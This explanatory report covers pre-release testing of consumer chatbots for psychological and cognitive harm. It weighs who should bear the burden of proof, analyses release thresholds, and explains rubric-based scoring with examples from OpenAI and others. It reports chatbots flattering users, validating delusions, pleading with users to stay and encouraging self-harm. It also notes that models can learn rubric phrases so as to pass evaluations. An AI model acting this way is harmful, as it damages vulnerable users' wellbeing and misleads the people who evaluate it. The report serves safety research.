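# Testing consumer AI products for psychological and cognitive harm before release, and who must prove them safe

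## The products, the harms and the terms used in testing

Consumer AI products are chatbots, apps, toys and assistants built on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce fluent replies. Hundreds of millions of people use them for homework, office work, advice, comfort and company, and the conversations can change how people feel, what they believe and how well they think. Testing for psychological and cognitive harm means looking for those changes, or for behaviour likely to cause them, before a product or a new version of it reaches the public. The practice is new, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced only in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests for its future models.

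Psychological harm is a worsening of a person's mental health or emotional life. Cognitive harm is a loss in how well a person learns, reasons, judges or performs without the AI. For example, someone who writes better reports with an assistant, but now writes worse ones without it than they used to, has suffered a cognitive harm that nobody will notice while the assistant is available.

### Products and features

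General assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini take on almost any task a user can describe. A companion chatbot is an AI system that gives human-like replies and can sustain a relationship with a user over many conversations; Replika, Character.AI and Nomi advertise themselves this way. AI toys connect a language model to a microphone and speaker in a doll or stuffed animal, so the typical user is a child. AI tutors explain schoolwork, set exercises and mark answers.

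A product's label is a weak guide to how people use it, though. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's commission on technology and science (JCOTS), cites a British survey in which teenagers' preferred "companion" was ChatGPT. It also cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that only 5% of people using AI for emotional support did so with a product marketed for companionship. In a six-month interview-style study, participants who began with practical tasks often drifted into intimate conversation. A general assistant that remembers its user and discusses the user's divorce every evening is working as a companion chatbot, and a tester who exempts it because of its marketing will miss most of the people at risk. The label still carries some information. In a comparison of replies to adolescents' mental health emergencies that JCOTS summarises, general assistants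 responded appropriately more than 80% of the time and companion chatbots 22.2% of the time.

Some features make it easier for users to become attached to a product. Memory carries facts and moods from one conversation into the next, so the product can bring up the user's mother or last week's theory about the neighbours. Voice adds tone and lets children who cannot yet read use the product. A persona gives the model a name, a manner and professed feelings. Notifications let the product start the contact. Daily streaks, or an "I'll miss you" when a user signs off, make it harder to stop. Long sessions also matter because, as JCOTS notes, safeguards that work in a short exchange can fail in a long one. OpenAI has added reminders to take breaks.

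These features are not limited to companion apps. OpenAI's Dots, a round-the-clock work agent launched in September 2026, lets users choose its name and appearance and give it instructions by voice call, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI 年度发布会最全总结* (2026), a Chinese press summary of the launch.

All these products can show sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. It arises partly because developers train models on human ratings, which tend to favour agreeable answers. Testers cannot measure a product's risk just by counting its risky features, because those features can also help users. JCOTS points out that a follow-up question may prolong a session or teach the user something, and that a warm, unjudging tone gives some people room to reflect. The commission found little evidence so far that any particular feature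 causes harm across the population.

### The harms, with an example of each

Emotional reliance is unhealthy dependence on or attachment to an AI system. OpenAI uses the term this way, but *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the unhealthy pattern "emotional overreliance" and uses "reliance" for comfort-seeking that may be harmless. In a case the paper takes from earlier research, some users of the companion app Soulmate described losing a relationship when the app shut down, and reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping.

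A chatbot can also reinforce a delusion. In one of OpenAI's sample conversations, a frightened user believes that aircraft hover over the house and insert thoughts. Helping the user log the flights would strengthen the belief. OpenAI instead wants the model to say gently that no aircraft can do this, offer a few calming exercises and suggest talking to a professional or someone the user trusts.

Poor replies to suicidal users are the most serious of these harms, and families have sued over several deaths. JCOTS summarises a 2026 analysis of more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who said that chatbot use had severely harmed them. When these users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in almost 10%. Because the researchers chose people who already reported severe harm, the conversations were probably worse than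 typical ones.

Withdrawal from people tends to be less noticeable. Someone who brings every quarrel to a chatbot that always takes their side may start to find friends hard work. In an experiment that JCOTS describes, participants who talked with a sycophantic AI reported less satisfaction with their real social interactions.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, cites studies of two cognitive harms, lost skill and weaker judgement. In a clinical study, doctors' ability to find tumours unaided had dropped by about 6% three months after AI support was introduced. In an experiment, 2,784 people checked labels that an AI had suggested. They left more of the AI's errors uncorrected when correcting them took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. Psychologists call this automation bias, the habit of relying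 too heavily on automated output and discounting evidence against it.

People have false confidence when they think they have learned more than they have. A pupil whose AI tutor supplies the key step in every exercise may feel ready for the exam and fail it. Testers cannot detect this harm with their cheapest method, a questionnaire that asks users to rate their own understanding, because users with false confidence will rate it too highly.

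### How many people show signs of attachment

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of the users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. (The same post gives 0.15% for a separate matter, users whose conversations contain explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the two are easy to mix up.) ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, according to The Keyword's *chatgpt hits 900 million weekly active users*. The conversion is short:

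0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people a week.

By September 2026 the weekly audience had grown to 1.2 billion, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). If the share had stayed the same, the number would now be 1.8 million. Nothing published with the newer figure shows that it did, and both the model and its users have changed since the share was measured.

Even the number of ChatGPT users is uncertain. According to a footnote in OpenAI's 2025 usage research, cited in Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, a person who has two accounts, or who visits from two devices without logging in, can be counted twice.

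A larger difficulty is that the target is rare. OpenAI warns that a system sensitive enough to catch most of the relevant conversations will also flag some innocent ones. As a hypothetical example, if 1,500 of a million users have an unhealthy attachment, a detector that catches 90% of them finds 1,350 and misses 150. If it also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other 998,500 users, it adds about 1,000 false alarms, which make up over 40% of the users flagged. OpenAI says its estimates may change materially as its methods improve, and that caveat matters when the target is this rare.

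The estimate also doesn't show how long people's difficulties last. If the same people are counted every week, 1.2 million people are in lasting difficulty, but if the group changes, the total over a year is far higher and most of those people are in difficulty only briefly. The estimate also doesn't show that anyone became worse off, or that ChatGPT was the cause. A lonely person may rely on a chatbot because they are already lonely, and they would be counted in the same way. Because the estimate covers only ChatGPT, it provides no information about other products, such as Replika or a talking toy bear.

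Bengio and colleagues conclude that some users have developed, or risk developing, pathological dependence, and that signs of it are associated with heavy use. They are much more cautious about causes. Some studies of companion chatbots link heavy use to greater loneliness and less contact with people, others find that chatbots reduce loneliness, and others detect no measurable effect on emotional dependence or social health. Existing vulnerabilities seem to lead people to use chatbots more, which would produce a correlation between heavy use and harm even if chatbots had no effect. They found no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental health condition, and noted that long-term studies are scarce. This scarcity limits what can be concluded both from studies that found harm and from those that found no effect.

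### 185 accounts of harm

The cases that worry clinicians most are too rare and too private to show up well in a survey of ordinary users. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026), published in September 2026 by a team based mainly at King's College London, instead used reports submitted through a web form run by the Human Line Project, a support group, between August 2025 and February 2026. After removing duplicates, empty forms and reports with too little detail, the team had 95 first-hand accounts and 90 from other people, mostly close relatives and partners. A pair of clinically experienced raters coded what each account described, and a third rater settled disagreements.

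The raters found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102 of the 185 accounts (55.1%), and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the beliefs. The most common theme was a conviction that the AI was conscious. Social isolation appeared in 56.8% of accounts, relationship breakdown in 33.0% and job loss in 16.8%. Four second-hand accounts described a death by suicide. The median age of users was 35, and the median duration of use was 12 months in the 64 accounts that reported it.

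Such accounts are hard to code. The two raters agreed on whether delusions were present 70.8% of the time, a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Isolation was 53.9 percentage points more common in second-hand accounts than in first-hand ones. Morrin and colleagues suggest this may be because people in the middle of a delusion do not recognise what is happening to them, or because relatives write in about the most conspicuous cases. The form for relatives also included a direct question about whether the person had become isolated, which may have prompted some of the answers.

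The research team could not verify the individual reports, but a single true account among the 185 would be enough to refute the claim that nobody comes to harm while using a chatbot.

The 185 forms don't show how common these harms are, because the people who filled them in selected themselves. Users who came to no harm had no reason to write, and many who were harmed will never have heard of the group. The forms could represent nearly all the cases in the world or one in ten thousand of them. The percentages within the sample have the same weakness. The 68.1% of accounts that involved ChatGPT may reflect only how many people use it, and the 55.1% with delusions describes only the people who contacted this support group.

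The accounts also can't show that chatbots caused the harm, because nobody can see what would have happened to the same people without them. Some people develop a first psychosis every year, and with hundreds of millions of chatbot users, some will be talking to a chatbot when it happens. About a third of the accounts mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis. Where writers gave a date, the onset of harm clustered in the middle of 2025, soon after OpenAI released an overly sycophantic update to its GPT-4o model and extended ChatGPT's memory across conversations. Morrin and colleagues mention this coincidence but add that growing use could explain the cluster equally well. They call their findings a preliminary signal, but the findings still give testers a list of situations to build tests around.

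### Measures and proof

A behaviour measure scores what the model says or does, while an outcome measure records what happens to the person who uses the product. OpenAI's post reports behaviour measures. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, automated scoring rated 97% of the updated model's replies compliant with the company's guidelines, compared with 50% for the previous version. These scores don't measure whether any user became less dependent.

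A chatbot can score well on a measure of its behaviour and still lead to a bad outcome for the user. For example, a recently divorced man might talk every night to a chatbot whose replies are all kind and honest, and many of them might suggest that he call his sister. Every reply would pass a rubric. But the conversations are pleasant and always available, and after three months he might have stopped answering his sister's messages. A chatbot that behaves badly can also leave its user better off. If the same man instead used a cruder product that flattered him and pleaded with him to stay whenever he said goodnight, it would fail the rubric badly. But he might find it comical, use it for a fortnight to rehearse what he wants to say to his sister, and then call her.

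Nguyen and colleagues found a gap of this kind in 114 real conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. Behaviours associated with emotional overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, and observable harm appeared in 10.5%. They also argue that scoring each reply separately can miss the problem, since a supportive answer may be fine by itself but encourage someone to withdraw from people when repeated for months. Their harm figure comes from transcripts, so it leaves out whatever the users never typed, and the man in the example might not mention his sister's messages.

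Either sort of measure leaves open who must produce the evidence and how strong it must be. The party with the burden of proof must supply the evidence on a question, and loses if it falls short. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet that burden. Courts use several standards, from "more likely than not" in most civil cases to "beyond reasonable doubt" in criminal ones.

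The burden of proof and the standard of proof can each decide a case even when the facts stay the same. Suppose a company has excellent behaviour scores for a new companion chatbot but no outcome data, and the outside research is as mixed as Bengio and colleagues describe. If critics must show that the product is harmful, they fail and it goes on sale. If the company must show that the product is safe for its users, the company fails and the product is held back. A low enough standard could reverse either result. Critics might succeed if they had to show only a credible risk, and the company might succeed if it needed only good behaviour scores.

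## Deciding who must show what before release

Before anyone designs a test of a chatbot, somebody has to decide who must produce the evidence, and what happens to the product if no evidence arrives. Governments decided this long ago for other things that people buy, and they decided it differently for vitamins, solvents, toys and medicines. Their answers come down to four rules:

- Open sale: the product may go on sale unless somebody else shows that it does harm.
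- Test and disclose: the maker must test the product and hand over the results, but has no pass mark to reach.
- Stated limit: the maker may sell the product only after showing that its risk is below a fixed figure.
- Prior approval: the maker may sell the product only after a regulator has examined the evidence and agreed.

### The rules at work in other products

Dietary supplements in the United States come close to open sale. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no authority to approve them before firms market them, and a firm generally need not show the agency its safety evidence at any point, according to the FDA's *Questions and Answers on Dietary Supplements*. Firms have a legal duty to sell safe products, but if the government believes a firm has broken that duty, the supplement provisions of the U.S. Code's *Title 21* require the government to prove every element of its case.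 However, the government need only show a "significant or unreasonable risk" of illness or injury. The FDA holds that it can ban a supplement without proving that the supplement has hurt anyone, according to The Tan Sheet's *DSHEA "Unreasonable Risk" Standard Does Not Require Proof Of Harm*.

A supplement firm pays for whatever testing it chooses to do, and the public pays for any case that the product is unsafe. A supplement nobody has studied stays on sale, and the FDA often doesn't know it exists. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Dietary Supplements* (2013) gives the number of supplements on the market as 4,000 in 1994, when Congress passed the current law, and about 55,000 in 2009. The law is stricter about most ingredients first marketed after October 1994. A firm must send the FDA its safety information on these 75 days before sale, and selling one without enough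 information is unlawful, but the government would still have to prove that the information was inadequate.

The EU's chemicals law, REACH, begins with a form of test and disclose. According to the European Commission, one of the main reasons for adopting it was that companies had sold many substances for years, sometimes in very large amounts, without enough information on their hazards. *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), as it stood in January 2020, requires a company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance in a year to register it first, under an article headed "No data, no market". The data required increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes, and from 10 tonnes the company must also write a chemical safety report. Companies pay for the studies and a registration fee, but they must share existing data, which ECHA, the European Chemicals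 Agency, describes as a way to reduce costs and animal testing.

ECHA then has three weeks to check that the registration is complete. The check does not cover the quality or adequacy of the data, and a company that hears no objection in that time may go ahead. At 100 tonnes and above, a company can begin sales with only proposals for some of the required studies. Authorities can later evaluate, restrict or ban a substance, so REACH goes well beyond disclosure. But registration alone has produced a lot of poor data. Slides from ECHA quote an official review that found important gaps in the dossiers, which made it harder to identify the substances most in need of regulation. Only 25% of dossier owners routinely reviewed their data, and half of all updates came at ECHA's request.

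Children's products in the United States must meet stated limits. For example, a product designed mainly for children aged 12 or younger is a banned hazardous substance if it contains more than 100 parts per million of lead (Consumer Product Safety Commission [CPSC], 2013). Under the CPSC's *Third Party Testing Guidance*, the manufacturer or importer must have samples tested by one of the more than 600 laboratories the commission has accepted. If the samples pass, the company issues a certificate. It must test again after any material change to the product, and periodically while production continues. The certificate must accompany every shipment, according to the CPSC's *Children's Product Certificate*, so a company cannot lawfully ship a product without evidence that it meets the limits.

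This works for lead because laboratories can measure it precisely and decades of medical research had already connected it to harm in children. Chatbots have no equivalent. Monperrus and Stenqvist, who are developing chatbot safety tests they hope to sell, said in an interview with Frances (2026), *Stress Testing Chatbots to Make Them Safe*, that there is no agreed benchmark for "safe enough" and that anyone can claim their chatbot is safe. A regulator could set a similar rule for chatbots tomorrow, such as requiring 97% of replies to comply with a rubric, but it would lack the research connecting that number to what happens to a child.

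The drug provisions of the U.S. Code's *Title 21* bar anyone from selling a new drug without prior approval, and the applicant must submit full reports of the investigations into whether the drug is safe and whether it works. The FDA has 180 days to decide, or longer if the applicant agrees. The burden of proof is on the applicant. Under the eCFR's *Refusal to approve an NDA*, the federal rule on new drug applications, the FDA may refuse a drug if the tests show that it is unsafe, but also if the results "do not show" that it is safe, or if there is too little information to tell. The applicant pays for the trials and contributes to the cost of the review. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists a fee of $4,600,753 for an application with clinical data in fiscal year 2027.

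The table applies each rule to the companion chatbot imagined earlier, which has excellent behaviour scores but no outcome data.

| Rule | Existing example | Who pays for evidence before sale | If there is no evidence | The chatbot with behaviour scores only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sale | US dietary supplements | Usually nobody has to | Sale goes ahead | Goes on sale |
| Test and disclose | Registration under REACH | Maker or importer | No sale | Goes on sale, unless the required tests include outcomes |
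| Stated limit | US children's products | Maker or importer | No sale | Depends on whether the limit is for behaviour or outcomes |
| Prior approval | US new drugs | Applicant | No sale | Probably held back |

Lawmakers now face the same choice for chatbots, and California's Adam's Law is one answer to it.

### A threshold for release

None of these rules fixes how much risk is too much. A short calculation gives a starting point. Let B be the total benefit of releasing a product if it is safe, H the net harm of releasing it if it is not, and p the probability that it is not. "Net" means that H already allows for whatever good a harmful product also does. If the maker holds the product back, nothing changes, so the value is zero. Releasing it is worthwhile when the expected benefit is larger than the expected harm:

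(1 − p) × B > p × H

B > p × (B + H)

p < B / (B + H)

If the harm would be nine times the benefit (H = 9B), the threshold is B / (B + 9B) = 0.1, so the maker should release the product only if the probability of harm is below 10%.

A product that is good for nearly everyone can still have a ratio of nine. For example, a hypothetical companion app has a million users. If it is safe, each user gains one unit of wellbeing, so B is 1,000,000. If it is unsafe, 1% of users each lose 1,000 units and the rest still gain one. The net harm is then 10,000 × 1,000 − 990,000 × 1 = 9,010,000, or about nine times B. A survey would find 99% of users pleased with the app, but the maker should still keep it off the market unless it can be more than 90% sure the app is safe.

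The threshold moves quickly with H:

| Net harm if unsafe | Highest acceptable probability of harm |
|---|---|
| H = B/4 | 0.8 |
| H = B | 0.5 |
| H = 4B | 0.2 |
| H = 9B | 0.1 |
| H = 99B | 0.01 |

When H equals B, the threshold is the "more likely than not" standard used in civil courts. That standard makes sense only if wrongly releasing a product is exactly as bad as wrongly holding one back. When the harm H is large, doubling it roughly halves the acceptable probability.

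A company weighing only its own interests will accept a higher probability of harm. If it collects the whole benefit as revenue but bears only a tenth of the harm, its private H is 0.9B and its threshold is 1/1.9, or about 0.53. It could rationally release a product that was slightly more likely than not to do harm, while the public would want a probability below 0.1. Product liability narrows this gap by making companies pay for some of the harm afterwards.

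The calculation treats a product as simply safe or unsafe, and it lets small pleasures for many people outweigh a catastrophe for a few, which some people will reject on moral grounds. It also requires a value for p, which may be little more than a guess for a new companion chatbot. The burden of proof matters most in such cases, because it determines what happens when nobody can say which side of the threshold a product is on.

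### The cost of error and the evidence needed

The philosopher of science Richard Rudner reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis completely certain, he argued, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Rudner pointed out that we rightly want much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

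Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject anything, because they can report a probability and leave the decision to whoever has to act on it. This is good but incomplete advice for release decisions. If a testing team reports "we estimate a 6% chance of net harm", an executive or regulator can apply their own B and H. A team that reports "safe" has already applied its own B and H without disclosing them.

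In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas showed why the advice doesn't go far enough. Scientists make judgements that carry a risk of error long before they calculate any probability. Her main example was research on dioxin, an industrial pollutant, in which separate groups of pathologists examined the same rat liver slides and counted different numbers of tumours. A pathologist who tends to call borderline slides benign will miss more real cancers, one who tends to call them malignant will raise more false alarms, and no neutral way of reading them avoids both errors.

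Chatbot tests produce many borderline cases. Even the clinically experienced raters in Morrin and colleagues' study often disagreed about whether an account described delusions. If a company's own staff settle such disagreements, the company can meet a strict release threshold without changing its product if they rule every disputed case "not a delusion". So deciding who must show safety also means deciding who rules on the doubtful cases. One modest safeguard is to calculate the result twice, counting every doubtful case first as harmful and then as harmless, and see whether the release decision changes.

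### Reasons to put the burden on the maker

The company that makes a product holds the data on how people use it. OpenAI could estimate how many ChatGPT users show signs of attachment because it has their conversations, whereas Morrin and colleagues had to work from forms that people chose to send to a support group. This is a strong reason to require companies to disclose their data, but by itself a weaker reason to put the whole burden of proof on them. A law could instead make companies open their data to independent researchers and leave the researchers to make the case.

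Before release, only the maker has the product, so leaving the testing to outsiders means in practice that the product is tested on the public. The maker can usually test more cheaply too, since it already has the engineers, the logs and the means to change the model. Who should test is less clear when a small company builds a companion app on a large developer's model, because neither company controls everything that affects the user. The CPSC has dealt with the same problem in toys by letting a toy company rely on a supplier's test reports for a component if it takes due care. Similarly, the model's developer could test how the model replies to suicidal users, and the app company could test the persona, memory and notifications that it added.

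A third argument is about fairness. Dignum, Ericson and Tucker (2025) argue in *AI Chatbots Are Not Therapists. Reducing Harm Requires Regulation* that companies design chatbots to win people's trust and encourage reliance, and that expecting individuals to resist is neither fair nor effective. They place responsibility on developers and regulators. It seems right that those who profit from a risk should pay to investigate it, but their profit is also a reason to doubt the results. The CPSC's rule that an accepted outside laboratory must do the tests is only a partial remedy, because a laboratory, or a firm such as the one Monperrus and Stenqvist are building, still wants the client to come back.

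Finally, a chatbot reaches a very large number of people at once. This does not change the release threshold, because ten times as many users means ten times the benefit and ten times the harm, which leaves B/(B + H) unchanged. Scale is a reason to test more thoroughly, however, because an error in a widely used product harms many people before anyone notices it, and because the cost of testing is spread over more users. A hypothetical $500,000 study costs 50 cents per person for a product with a million users and $100 per person for one with 5,000.

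### Reasons against, and how well they hold up

None of the existing rules requires proof that a product will never harm anyone. The limit for lead is 100 parts per million, not zero, and the law on new supplement ingredients refers to "reasonable assurance". The FDA judges a drug under the conditions of use on its label. The threshold calculation doesn't require p to reach zero either. Companies sometimes object that nobody can prove a negative, and no study can show that a chatbot will never harm anyone, but this is a valid objection only to a rule that requires certainty. It is also a good reason to write down the required standard of proof before testing begins, so that critics can't keep raising the objection afterwards.

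Delay is a more serious objection, because people whom the product would have helped have to wait. Some of the studies that Bengio and colleagues reviewed did find that companion chatbots reduced loneliness. How much the delay matters can be worked out in a simple case. Suppose a product will be on the market for three years, with B = 100, H = 900 and a 5% chance that it is harmful, and that a three-month study would reveal the truth for certain. The expected values are:

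- release now and never check: 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 900 = 50
- study for three months, then release if safe: 0.95 × 100 × 33/36 ≈ 87
- release now, run the same study on users, and withdraw the product if it is harmful: 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 900 × 3/36 ≈ 91

Checking is far better than not checking, and here checking after release is slightly better than checking before it. If the chance of harm were 20%, the last two figures would be about 73 and 65, and waiting would be better. The ranking changes at 10%, the same threshold as before.

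The case for releasing first depends on some generous assumptions, though. Harm has to build up evenly and stop when the company withdraws the product. A suicide in the second month can't be reversed, and withdrawal can do harm of its own, as it did to the Soulmate users who grieved when their app shut down. The company also has to carry out the study and act on a bad result, after it has begun to earn money from the product. The old market in chemicals, with years of sales and too little information, is not encouraging on that point. (Real studies also miss things, so a clean result lowers p without making it zero.)

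Another objection is that the cost of evidence shuts out small firms. Regulators have responded with some relief. REACH requires less data for smaller quantities, and the FDA can waive its fee for a small business's first application. The CPSC lets firms that make under 7,500 units of a product in a year meet some requirements through what it calls "a lower burden of proof", such as testing the product themselves. But the CPSC's *Small Batch* allows no relief for hazards that include lead paint, cribs, pacifiers and small parts, so even the smallest maker must use an accepted laboratory for these. Comments summarised in the CPSC's *Regulatory Flexibility Act Review of Testing and Labeling Regulations* indicate that testing costs are still significant for some small businesses.

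The same division would suit chatbots. A new app with 3,000 users could reasonably skip a long trial of its effects on loneliness, but not a test of how it answers a suicidal teenager. Having few users doesn't show that an app is safe. In the comparison JCOTS summarised, companion chatbots handled adolescents' mental health emergencies much worse than general assistants.

The last objection is that holding a product back carries risks too, because people will use something else. Dignum and colleagues concede that users who are frustrated by restrictions may turn to providers without safeguards. The threshold can take account of this. Let A be the value of what people would do without the product, which the first calculation set at zero. Release is then worthwhile when

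p < (B − A) / (B + H)

With H = 9B, the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.2 if the alternative is as harmful as the new product is beneficial (A = −B). It falls to 0.05 if people already have something half as good (A = B/2). The alternative matters most for updates. By OpenAI's own scoring, its updated model handled emotional reliance much better than the previous version did. A rule that held back every update until the maker had full outcome data would have kept the worse model in use. It makes more sense to ask the maker of an update to show that the new version is no worse than the current one. A product entering the market for the first time replaces no earlier version, so its maker can't rely on this argument.

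### The precautionary principle

All of this assumes that someone can roughly estimate p. The precautionary principle is a family of rules for cases where nobody can. In the weak version, which governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The stronger Wingspread Statement, which scientists and activists issued in 1998, calls for precautionary measures even where science has not fully established cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. For companion chatbots, the weak version would let a regulator act before long-term studies exist, and the strong version would keep new chatbots off the market until their makers had shown them to be safe.

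Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything, including precaution. Most decisions carry risks on every side. Strict drug approval keeps harmful drugs from patients, but it also keeps helpful ones from them, and some patients die waiting. If a possible serious harm is enough to prohibit an action, the principle prohibits both approving the drug and refusing it. Sunstein thinks people fail to notice this because they focus on one vivid danger and overlook the others. The same could happen with chatbots, because a death after a long conversation with one makes the news, while nobody can report on the person who would have called a helpline if a chatbot had suggested it.

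Defenders of the principle have mostly answered by narrowing it. Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), would apply it only where decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains beyond what they can secure anyway, and face other options that could have an unacceptable outcome. In these conditions, it is reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), instead requires consistency, meaning that a version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also count against it. If the possibility that someone might die is enough to justify banning companion chatbots, it is also enough to rule out the ban, since a person who loses a source of support might die too. To pass Steel's test, a regulator has to require stronger evidence of harm than a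 mere possibility or choose a milder precaution.

These replies work, but they make the principle apply to much less. Gardiner's conditions fit some features of a chatbot better than they fit the whole product. If a companion chatbot pleads with users not to log off, the pleading gives them very little that they would miss, and its effect on a lonely or suicidal person is hard to predict and could be terrible. The maker should have to show that such a feature is safe before releasing it. A chatbot's ability to talk with someone in distress at three in the morning is different, because that person may have nobody else, and the benefit they would lose without it could be as large as the harm the regulator fears. To decide whether to allow that feature, the regulator needs at least rough estimates of p, B and H, and somebody has to run the tests that supply them.

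## Defining a harm and scoring the model's replies

The cheapest of these tests gives a chatbot a fixed set of difficult conversations and scores what it writes back. Nobody has to recruit volunteers, and a developer can repeat the test every time the model changes. The work has seven steps:

1. Choose a harm.
2. Write down what bad and good replies look like.
3. Collect test conversations.
4. Have clinicians label a sample of replies.
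5. Fix a pass mark.
6. Score the replies with an automated judge, a language model that scores another model's replies against a written rubric.
7. Check the judge against people.

The result measures the model's behaviour, and most mistakes in using it come from reading it as a count of people harmed.

### Describing the harm and the replies

A tester can't score "emotional reliance" until somebody has defined which replies encourage it. OpenAI writes guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing the features of sensitive conversations and how it does and doesn't want the model to reply. Its guide to emotional reliance distinguishes healthy use from signs that someone is attached only to the model, at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

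OpenAI has published an example of a reply it considers good. A user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. The chatbot thanks them, explains that it is there to add to what people give them, not replace it, and asks what makes talking to it easier. A bad reply would presumably agree that people are a disappointment. But the chatbot also offers to be there at any time, and its closing question invites the user to keep typing. Clinicians might score this reply differently, because some might find it warm while others might see the habit the test should catch.

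A rubric has to be more specific than "encourages real-world connection". Raters can fairly easily agree on whether a reply disparages the user's friends or pleads with the user to stay after they have said goodbye. But a list of forbidden behaviors misses any form of manipulation that nobody thought to include.

### Choosing conversations and asking clinicians

Testers can invent the conversations, ask experts to write them or take them from real use. Anthropic, which makes Claude, invented single messages about suicide and self-harm for one of its tests. Some show clear risk, such as a question about methods from a person in crisis. Others are harmless, like questions about prevention research, and the rest are ambiguous, such as requests for fiction. Without the harmless messages, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

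OpenAI built its October 2025 test sets for emotional reliance and mental health around cases that its existing models were handling badly, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). (A system card is the report on tests and safeguards published with a model.) The mental health set covers isolated delusions, psychosis and mania. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) explains that most of these hard conversations are very long and contain bad replies from past models, so the model under test has to change course partway through.

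More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners wrote ideal replies, analysed or rated the models' replies, or gave general advice. One clinician could do several of these jobs, so some who rated the new model may also have written replies of the kind it was supposed to imitate, an overlap that a cautious tester would avoid.

When OpenAI's clinicians judged whether a reply was desirable, they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Some of that agreement is luck, and Cohen's kappa, which Morrin and colleagues also used, removes it:

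kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two clinicians agree on 74% of replies. If each calls half the replies undesirable, they would agree on 50% by chance, and kappa is (0.74 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.48. If each calls only a fifth undesirable, chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and kappa is (0.74 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.19, which is not much better than chance. The percentage of agreement is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also publishes kappa, or at least the share of replies that each clinician called undesirable.

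Clinicians can disagree even when they score carefully, because psychiatrists differ over how directly to contradict a frightened patient's delusion. Training in the rubric will not settle that, and the disagreement limits how much weight small differences between models deserve. If clinicians disagree about roughly a quarter of replies, a gap of one or two percentage points between two good models may depend mainly on whose opinion went into the rubric.

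### The scores from October 2025

OpenAI's judge scored the 15 August 2025 version of GPT-5 and the 3 October update on the share of replies that contained nothing OpenAI's policies disallow. The score rose from 0.507 to 0.976 for emotional reliance and from 0.273 to 0.926 for mental health. Replies with disallowed content therefore fell by 95% on the emotional reliance set, from 49.3% to 2.4%, and by 90% on the mental health set, from 72.7% to 7.4%.

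To measure the change, OpenAI also estimated how often bad replies occurred in real traffic and had psychiatrists and psychologists rate more than 1,800 replies in difficult conversations.

| Fall in bad replies | Automated judge, hard set | Estimate from real traffic | Clinicians, difficult conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 95% | about 80% | 42% (507 replies) |
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 90% | 65% | 39% (677 replies) |
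| Suicide and self-harm | about 61% | 65% | 52% (630 replies) |

The clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, while the other two columns use the August version of GPT-5 as the baseline. The conversations differed too, so the table doesn't prove that the judge exaggerated. All three methods found an improvement in all three areas, which is decent evidence that the replies got better. But someone who saw only the jump from 0.273 to 0.926 would expect a much bigger change in everyday use than OpenAI estimated.

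The judge's figures also call for caution because OpenAI uses its taxonomies both to train the model and to track its performance. A model can learn the phrases that a rubric rewards without otherwise improving its replies. The clinicians' ratings give some protection against this, but it would be better to use a set of conversations and a group of raters that the training team never sees.

### Why a set of failures can't give a rate of harm

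OpenAI warns in every card that error rates on these sets do not represent average traffic. The reason is easy to see in a formula. Let s be the share of all conversations that are as hard as the ones in the set. Then

rate of bad replies in ordinary use = s × (failure rate on hard conversations) + (1 − s) × (failure rate on all the others)

The test measures only the failure rate on hard conversations. Suppose that rate is 7.4% and one conversation in 10,000 is this hard. If the model never fails in other conversations, it gives bad replies in about 7 conversations per million. If it fails in 0.01% of those other conversations, the total rises to about 107 per million, but the test score stays the same.

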